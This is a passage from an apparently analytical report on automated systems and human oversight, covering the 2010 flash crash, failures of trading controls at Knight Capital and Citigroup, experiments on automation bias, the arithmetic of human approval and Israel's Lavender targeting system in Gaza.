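The same fund company had sold on a similar scale within the previous year. That time, its staff entered some orders by hand and used algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

By 2:45:28 buyers' orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At that moment the exchange's Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it triggers when the next trades would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points either way. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade takes place. An auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

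Individual shares had no such safeguard and went on falling. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved strangely, so that staff could check the data. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Orders to sell at any price then reached placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honour, and shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

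The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but sales at 55 per cent below the earlier price stood. Cancellation also gives traders a reason to stay out of the market in the next crash, when buyers are needed. A trader who buys a falling share and sells something similar elsewhere may find afterwards that only one of the two trades stands.

### Did the fast traders cause it?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records identifying each of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts bought and sold constantly while holding little. In the three days before the crash, the 16 accounts made up about a third of all trading, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers held at most 1,500. During the fall, longer-term investors sold nearly 34,000 more contracts than they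 bought, far more than either the high-frequency traders or the market makers would take on.

The paper then compared second-by-second changes in holdings with changes in price. The usual relationship between the two shifted during the crash for the slower market makers, but stayed much the same for the high-frequency traders while prices fell. The high-frequency traders did sell about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices dropped further. An earlier version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version is more cautious about cause, because holdings and prices affect each other.

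Their finding suggests that testing each part of a system separately is not enough to prove the whole system safe. The fast programs seem to have behaved on 6 May much as they did on an ordinary day, reselling what they bought almost at once. A firm that tested one of them alone might have found nothing wrong.

Critics thought the official account put too much weight on one sale. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (Varma, 2010) found impressive graphs in it but few convincing explanations. The market data company Nanex argued that the seller's algorithm never sent orders that took the best available bid, but the academics Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders did. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with 22 criminal counts, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Just before the crash he had placed large E-mini orders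 that he meant to cancel. This practice, known as spoofing, misleads other traders and their programs about supply or demand. He pleaded guilty to two counts in 2016. Investigators had records of almost every trade, but how much he contributed to the fall is still disputed.

### Pauses and price bands

Exchanges introduced a market-wide pause in trading after the crash of October 1987. It was not triggered in 2010 because it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell about 9 per cent. The thresholds are now falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and the third stops it until the next morning.

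In June 2010, regulators introduced a rule for individual shares that paused trading for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The rule stopped trading only after a bad price had appeared, so from 2013 they replaced it with price bands. Exchanges reject trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5 per cent for most large companies in normal hours. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses.

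Prices turned at the moment of the five-second pause in 2010, which suggests that the pause worked, but this is a single case and nobody can observe the same afternoon without it. IFM (2011) objects that stopping futures while shares went on trading would have broken the link between the two markets, which depends on people who buy in one and sell in the other. On 24 August 2015, price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares were not trading.

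A pause can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its share markets for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the fourth trading day under the rule, the markets closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the 7 per cent halt could stop them. The American pauses worked as intended four times in March 2020, but the S&P 500 still fell 12 per cent on 16 March.

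More recent failures have come from the safeguards themselves, and a safeguard that every firm shares can fail for all of them at once. In January 2023 NYSE staff left a backup system running overnight, so the exchange's computers skipped the opening auctions for many shares, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades. In June 2024 a fault in the service that calculates price bands for NYSE-listed shares led to trading pauses in about 40 of them. Screens showed Berkshire Hathaway's main shares, worth over $600,000 each, down more than 99 per cent, and the exchange again cancelled trades.

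### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even with market-wide pauses, each firm has to prevent its own mistakes. The SEC's market access rule has applied to American brokers since 2011. According to Mondaq, it requires controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight, one of the largest brokers in American shares, was subject to the rule when its order router went wrong on 1 August 2012.

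The router, SMARS, received parent orders and sent out child orders until it had filled the parent orders. Knight had changed its code to handle a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) says that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and that no other technician checked. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

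Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight later moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the function. So when the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, issued in October 2013, the router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, an average of around 19,000 trades per order.

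Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) describes this as ignoring dozens of error messages, which is fair but incomplete. Knight had not set up these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

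Staff trying to find the cause then made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight also gathered the unwanted shares in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it, and the holdings reached billions of dollars. The mistake cost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Knight survived on emergency investment and merged with a rival, Getco, the following year.

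The staff were on the loop throughout and had 45 minutes, far longer than a Phalanx operator has, but they had no way to stop the router without first understanding what was wrong with it. A kill switch makes this possible by cancelling a firm's open orders and blocking new ones. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists, among the lessons of the case, controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Since 2018, European rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Someone still has to decide to use the kill switch, unless a limit triggers it automatically.

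Knight was the first firm the SEC (2013) charged under the market access rule, and it paid $12 million. The rule had been in force for more than a year when the router failed, and Knight had reviewed its own controls without finding the gap. Knight could not undo most of the damage, because NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, those with the largest price moves.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

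At Citigroup, a person did have to approve the order. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined the bank, describes what happened almost second by second. One of the tools for building such a basket was out of service, so the trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million in the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, and the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

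The trader did check the basket's value, but the field that should have shown it was wrong. The data feed that supplied the index price was down, so the software used −1 as the price, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting a sale of 58 million, saw that number and continued. Other fields showed the true value.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest as soft ones. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override. The warning about the basket's total value should have been the most useful, but it said only that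 the value was unavailable because market data was missing. The missing feed had therefore disabled two checks, the kind of common-mode failure that air-defence engineers worry about. A last box then gave the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Effect on the mistaken basket | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trader checks the value field | None | $444 billion |
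| Hard blocks on single shares | Stop 58 orders | $196 billion |
| Trader confirms the total | None | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | Keep out 7 orders | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspend 242 orders | $24.6 billion |
| Trader cancels at 09:10:30 | Stops the rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

Human approval stopped none of the basket before it reached the market, while automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94 per cent of its value. Much of the rest went unsold because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. After almost 14 minutes the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. One incident can't show how often traders facing such prompts catch their mistakes, and regulators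 rarely hear of the mistakes that traders catch in time. Laboratory studies of approval prompts can count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, on a different system that measured the bank's exposure to the market. It should have shown a holding worth about $1.1 billion but showed an $800 million position in the other direction, growing fast. Unlike the earlier field, this figure came from what the market had actually bought, so it didn't repeat the typing error.

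None of the staff responsible for spotting such problems told the trader. The team that normally monitored internal trading was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually served outside clients, received 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff telephoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling, but did not connect the fall to Citigroup. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

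Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had a hard block on the total value of a basket, installed in 2013 and set at $4 billion in 2022. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. London's $2 billion limits applied to each share separately, and most of the 349 orders were smaller than that. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 per cent during the turbulence of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident.

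The PRA had been warning the bank about its trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, an exchange had rejected both halves of a matched purchase and sale as too large. Citigroup's staff re-sent part of the purchase but did not see the alert about the sale in time, because the software did not rank alerts by size or link the two orders. The bank lost $2.7 million. A few weeks later, Citigroup's auditors examined 19 controls in the part of the business where the 2022 error would occur. They judged that all 19 were operating effectively, though four had design faults, and gave an overall score of 79 per cent. That score could not show whether a $444 billion typing mistake would reach the market. The bank tested its systems one at a time. Following an order through all of them might have exposed the gap.

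Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London, cut the limit for a single share to $250 million and put the price-move control back to 5 per cent. The two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million. The $4 billion limit is still 69 times the sale the trader intended, and would let through a mistaken order of $3 billion. A much lower limit would block genuine large orders, so someone would need the power to override it.

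### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, took the market crashes as a warning in *Army of None* (2018). He fears a "flash war", in which two countries' autonomous weapons react to each other and escalate a clash before anyone can stop it. One country's patrol drone might fire on the other's because its software has classified a sharp turn as an attack. Nearby machines might return fire, and commanders on both sides would learn of a battle that neither had ordered. This could happen even if every machine followed its rules, as the trading programs did in 2010.

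Markets recover from such episodes with help that armed forces would lack. An exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same instant because both have agreed to trade under its rules. No one has that authority over two opposing navies, and if one ship pauses alone, the other side can attack it unopposed. Exchanges can also cancel trades, though Knight's experience shows how seldom they do, whereas a sinking can't be reversed. Exchanges and regulators also require traders to keep accurate clocks and records. In the European Union, the fastest firms must keep their clocks within 100 millionths of a second of standard time. After a clash at sea, each government would have its own logs and good reasons to keep them secret, so even who fired first might remain unclear.

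Deception is also a bigger problem in war than in share trading. Sarao was prosecuted for placing orders meant to mislead other traders, but the law of war permits most ruses, including decoys and false radio signals. A competent enemy will study how a weapon's software reacts and try to trigger those reactions.

Weapons, however, are slow and scarce compared with orders to trade. Knight's router sent millions of orders, each using almost no resources. A Phalanx gun holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for roughly 20 seconds of firing before sailors have to reload it. Missiles and drones take minutes or hours to cover long distances, so commanders have some time to hold back the next wave if their communications still work. A runaway exchange of fire is therefore easiest to imagine between forces already very close together, or in cyber operations, where copying an attack takes almost no effort.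 No flash war has happened, so Scharre's case rests on analogy. The analogy supports caution where rival machines meet at short range, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such a war is.

The controls inside a single firm carry over better, because a commander can impose them without the enemy's consent. Citigroup's London desk had a limit for each share but none for the basket, and military rules can have the same gap. If officers assess expected civilian deaths one strike at a time, a thousand strikes may each pass although nobody would have approved the total. A cap on how many weapons a system may release per hour, which its operator cannot lift, would limit the damage from an unforeseen fault. So would releasing weapons gradually, as the bank's algorithm did with its sales. The trader discovered the error late, which suggests that the person in charge should also have a source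 of information that doesn't depend on the same input as the system, such as a second radar.

Hard limits are more dangerous in war, however. A limit that blocks a genuine trade may lose the firm some money while a manager sorts it out, but one that wrongly blocks an interceptor may result in the ship being hit. Stopping safely is also harder. After Knight shut down its router, it could spend the following hours getting rid of billions of dollars of shares. A warship that switches off its automatic defences during a missile attack has only its slower manual ones left. Any requirement that a weapon fail safely therefore has to specify what the weapon does after it stops. A kill switch suits a drone that can fly home much better than a gun that is the crew's last defence.

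## Experiments on how well people check a machine's advice

Experiments, unlike inquiries into a shooting or a trading loss, can measure what share of a machine's mistakes people catch, because the researchers plant the mistakes themselves. But experiments are less realistic, since many volunteers are students or members of the public working at simplified screens with little at stake.

### A simulated cockpit in the 1990s

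Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied it with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight trips of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

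Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions and caught the other 35 per cent, although the evidence against each instruction was on the same screen. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

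Even so, the aid raised the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100. People using it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The simulator counted every error equally. If an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event, the aid would have made things worse overall. A commander who thinks striking the wrong house is twice as bad as missing a launcher could therefore reject an aid that improves the average score.

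### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn had used for an identical experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

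Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then did ten real rounds, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or completely hidden. After each answer, a supposed team member gave a recommendation, and participants could keep or change their answer.

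Eight of the nine conditions combined three factors: whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that team member had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so even the "extensively tested" algorithm was wrong about half the time.

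Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

### What the percentages count

Those two figures include the trials in which the algorithm was right. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The model predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These rates are roughly double the first two figures because only about half the trials had wrong advice, and they are a better guide to how often people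 catch it.

These figures still make the human check look stronger than it was, because the study counts people as following advice only if they switch to it. A cadet who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and then heard the algorithm agree, had no reason to switch and is not counted among the errors. During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they started with the wrong answer in about 59 of the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice. Adding the 20 switches gives 79 wrong final answers, or 31 per cent. The cadets' catch rate would then be about 70 per cent, compared with the 92 per cent implied by the model's figure. This is a rough estimate, since time pressure may have made the first answers worse.

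The same definition is a bigger problem for measuring algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4 per cent of cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of civilians', and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the cadets' figure amounts to 229 trials, and the advice was right in only about 258, so cadets would have had to reject good advice nine times out of ten.

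It is more likely that in most of the 229 trials the cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The paper describes selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its total of 516 is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 is 524). At 77 per cent accuracy, about 199 of the 258 trials needed no change, which leaves around 30 of the 229 as real refusals. The published figures are therefore not enough to conclude that aversion was the more common error, or that cadets and civilians were equally prone to it.

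### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more sceptical of it. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

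The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, which is close to chance, and someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to the algorithm's. The gap between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so differences in skill may still explain part of the gap. West Point also selects its students, and the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

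Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the team member was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The paper presents this as good judgment, and paying attention to testing is sensible if the description is true. But the result could be read less favourably, because the cadets were responding to a label that made no difference to accuracy in this experiment. An army that calls its software "tested" may get more approvals from its officers whether or not the tests resembled the war they are fighting.

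The study has other limits. It was an online survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and 45 per cent of the cadets invited completed it, for a tiny course bonus. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The experiment also could not measure how often people miss a problem that the machine fails to report, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers. Skitka's students made many such errors, and a warship's crew could make them too if the system failed to report a missile.

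### Who defers to a machine, and when

In the full nine-country sample, people with a little background in AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI into one index and estimated how often people changed their answers after advice from an algorithm. The rate was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

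The measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it reflects deference more than error. The fall at the top of the index is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the curve is a reason to test how a short introductory course on AI affects officers before assuming that it makes them more careful.

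Skill at the task also mattered. People who got no practice rounds right changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. This is reassuring if the self-confident people's confidence was justified, and the practice rounds gave them some evidence that it was.

A machine's past reliability also affects how closely people check it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As with Patriot crews, a long run of correct decisions gives people little reason to stay alert. So people may catch a far smaller share of errors from an algorithm that is wrong once in fifty times than they did at West Point, where the algorithm was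 wrong half the time.

### When a person and a machine do better together

A human check might be worth having even if it misses many errors, if the person and the machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input, as in an approval step.

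The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results spread). Combinations of a person and a machine did better than people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 overall and by 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. The combination did 0.54 worse than the machine alone when the machine was the better of the two, but 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was.

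One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for two tasks, and found that people and an AI together can do worse or better than either does alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so people replaced some of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are better at telling when to trust the machine.

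The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the tasks had little to do with weapons. An average score also gives equal weight to approving a wrong strike and delaying a right one. A reviewer who stops ten wrong strikes and delays 15 right ones has lowered the system's accuracy, yet many commanders and nearly all civilians at risk would want the reviewer to stay. Still, the finding challenges the assumption that human approval automatically improves decisions. Whether approval helps depends on how well the officer and the software each judge the same targets alone, so an army has to measure both before it can know.

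### Remedies

Urging people to check a machine's advice has little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students three kinds of instruction about the aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

| What students heard about checking | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 36% |
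| They must check it | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must check it, because people tend to make two specific kinds of error with such aids | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Explaining the two errors did not reduce how many events students missed when the aid stayed silent. The "Verify" prompt had no effect on either error. It appeared on every directive, right or wrong, so it did not help students pick out the wrong ones, much like the long list of warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed with one click.

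Two-person crews caught no more of the wrong directives than students working alone. On average, crews caught about 46 per cent. If two people each caught 46 per cent independently, a pair would catch 71 per cent (1 − 0.54²). The co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot pressed the buttons, so the experiment did not fairly test two people with equal roles. But a parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. Armed forces that require several signatures on a strike should not assume that each one is an independent check, since every signatory may believe that another has checked.

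Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations of the machine's reasoning, a popular remedy, nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, favours designs that make users question a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

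The West Point task contained one such design, though for measurement: participants had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. An approval screen normally shows the machine's answer first, so a reviewer who has read "enemy" looks at the picture with that in mind. Recording the reviewer's judgment first would take little effort where time allows. It would also leave a record of how often the reviewer and the machine disagree and which turns out to be right.

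Supervisors could also add known errors to the queue, with safeguards to prevent anyone from acting on them. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planted errors keep errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stop looking, and they let a unit measure what share of them its reviewers catch. But they have to resemble real errors, or the unit will overestimate how well its reviewers catch those.

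CSET lists organisational processes alongside training and design as ways to reduce automation bias. If commanders issue standing orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, as the Army trained Patriot crews to do, a better screen will not correct that. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers. Randomly assigning some of them to training on automation errors would help, because simply comparing soldiers with civilians cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection.

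### The arithmetic of approval

Two short formulas show what an approval step can achieve. The time available for each decision is

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes worked ÷ targets

and the number of errors that get through is

wrong approvals = targets × machine error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers each spend eight hours checking them. That allows 20 × 480 ÷ 1,000, or 9.6 minutes per target, which falls to 4.8 minutes per reviewer if two must examine each one. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the proposed targets, or 100 a day, are wrong. The table assumes that reviewers approve every correct target. Its two middle catch rates come from the students Skitka tested and are meant only to give a sense of scale.

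| Catch rate | Wrong approvals per day | Wrong approvals in 30 days | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 3,000 | 10.0% |
| 35% | 65 | 1,950 | 6.7% |
| 57% | 43 | 1,290 | 4.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 300 | 1.1% |

Halving the machine's error rate would reduce wrong approvals as much as raising the share of errors people catch from 35 to 67.5 per cent. But if people check a more accurate machine less carefully, the catch rate falls as the machine improves. At 1,000 recommendations a day, a machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, with a catch rate of 60 per cent, produces 40 wrong approvals a day. If its error rate falls to 6 per cent but the catch rate drops to 20 per cent, there are 48. With the same 20 per cent catch rate, an error rate of 2 per cent would leave only 16, so a large enough improvement in the machine still reduces wrong approvals, though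 a modest one may not.

Reviewers can also spend more time on some targets than others. If a thorough check takes 30 minutes and catches 90 per cent of errors, the same 20 people can complete 320 a day. If they chose those 320 targets at random and approved the rest unread, about 71 wrong targets would get through, slightly more than if they checked every target hurriedly and caught 35 per cent of errors. If they could pick 320 targets that contained half of all the errors, the number would fall to 55. To do that, they would need some way to tell where the machine is likely to be wrong, and its own confidence scores may be a poor guide.

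None of these figures accounts for genuine targets that reviewers wrongly reject. If reviewers rejected one in ten of the 900 genuine targets in the example, they would miss 90 a day, and in an air-defence battle some of those could be incoming missiles.

### Why the reviewer needs another source

More time doesn't help a reviewer who sees only the evidence the software used, if that evidence is wrong. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, although the army moved out years ago. The software proposes the building as a target and shows the database entry as evidence. A careful reviewer opens the entry, reads "barracks" and approves. The error is in the record, so anyone else who relies on it will reach the same conclusion. A database error also preceded the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

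If s is the share of the machine's errors that come from faulty data, and the reviewer sees only that data with no sign of the fault, then

highest possible catch rate = 1 − s

When s is 70 per cent, even a perfect reviewer with unlimited time would catch at most 30 per cent of the errors. A second look at the same screen can reveal these errors, such as a misread image or a rule applied to the wrong case.

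A reviewer's confirmation is most useful when the reviewer would probably have rejected a wrong answer. In an invented example, a machine picks the correct target nine times in ten. A reviewer who looks at the same picture as the software confirms 95 per cent of its correct targets but also 90 per cent of its wrong ones. That confirmation raises the chance that the target is correct only from 90 to 90.5 per cent. If the reviewer used a separate source that still confirmed 95 per cent of the correct targets but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance would rise to 97.7 per cent. Citigroup's trader also found the mistake only on a separate system.

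The second source has to be independent of the first, because two reports that trace to one informant, or two maps drawn from one database, will usually agree even when they are wrong. Reviewers therefore need to know where each piece of evidence came from and how old it is. They also have to use the second source. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, a few centimetres from the aid's instructions, and still followed most of the wrong instructions. A stricter procedure would have the reviewer examine the second source and record a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. If that takes 30 minutes per target, the force in the example needs 63 reviewers instead of 20, or it has to propose about a third as many targets.

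## Lavender: Israel's machine-made target lists in Gaza

Before the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts had to confirm each proposed target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the work. The war began when Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. In the weeks that followed, officers approved attacks on people whom a program called Lavender had marked, in some cases after checking only that the target was male. How often that happened is disputed, and Israel's military denies using AI to identify fighters.

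Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a fighter for Hamas or for Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, revealed the system, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers. A second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings, tunnels and rocket sites as targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the army, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. That was more than twice as many as in all 51 days of the 2014 war, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*.

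### From data to strike

Israel collects phone records, payments, drone footage and information about family ties in Gaza. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says Lavender analyses this data using positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers give the software data on a few confirmed militants, the "positives", and on many people nobody has labelled either way. The software finds what the confirmed militants have in common and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses can raise a person's score.

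The method is suited to finding members of a secret organisation, because most of them are unknown. But engineers have no list of confirmed civilians, so they can't directly count how many civilians the software wrongly marks. To estimate that number, someone has to investigate each name in a sample of the results.

| Stage | What the software reportedly does | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
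| Training | Learns patterns from known militants | Who counts as a militant |
| Threshold | Lists everyone who scores above it | How high to set it |
| Review | Passes the name to an officer | Whether the evidence supports it |
| Location | Alerts an officer when the target enters his family home (a program called "Where's Daddy?") | Whom to track, and whether to attack the home |
| Civilian estimate | Estimates how many people are in the building | Whether to refuse, wait or use a smaller weapon |
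| Strike | Nothing reported | Whether the target is still there |

Decisions at the first two stages affect far more people than a single approval does. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. This made the software more likely to mark civilians who used their phones in similar ways. A senior officer, "B.", said that on days without enough targets, they lowered the threshold for attack. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

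### Lowering the threshold

A small change in the threshold can add many wrong names. In this invented example, software scores a million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At a threshold of 80, it lists 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.2 per cent of the 970,000 civilians.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12,000 | 485 | 3.9% |
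| 80 | 18,000 | 1,940 | 9.7% |
| 70 | 22,500 | 6,790 | 23.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 9,350 names, and more than half of them (4,850) are civilians, although the list as a whole is still 77 per cent accurate. If an army tested its list at 80 and later moved to 70, it might keep quoting the outdated accuracy of 90 per cent.

### How accurate was the list?

According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found the system 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

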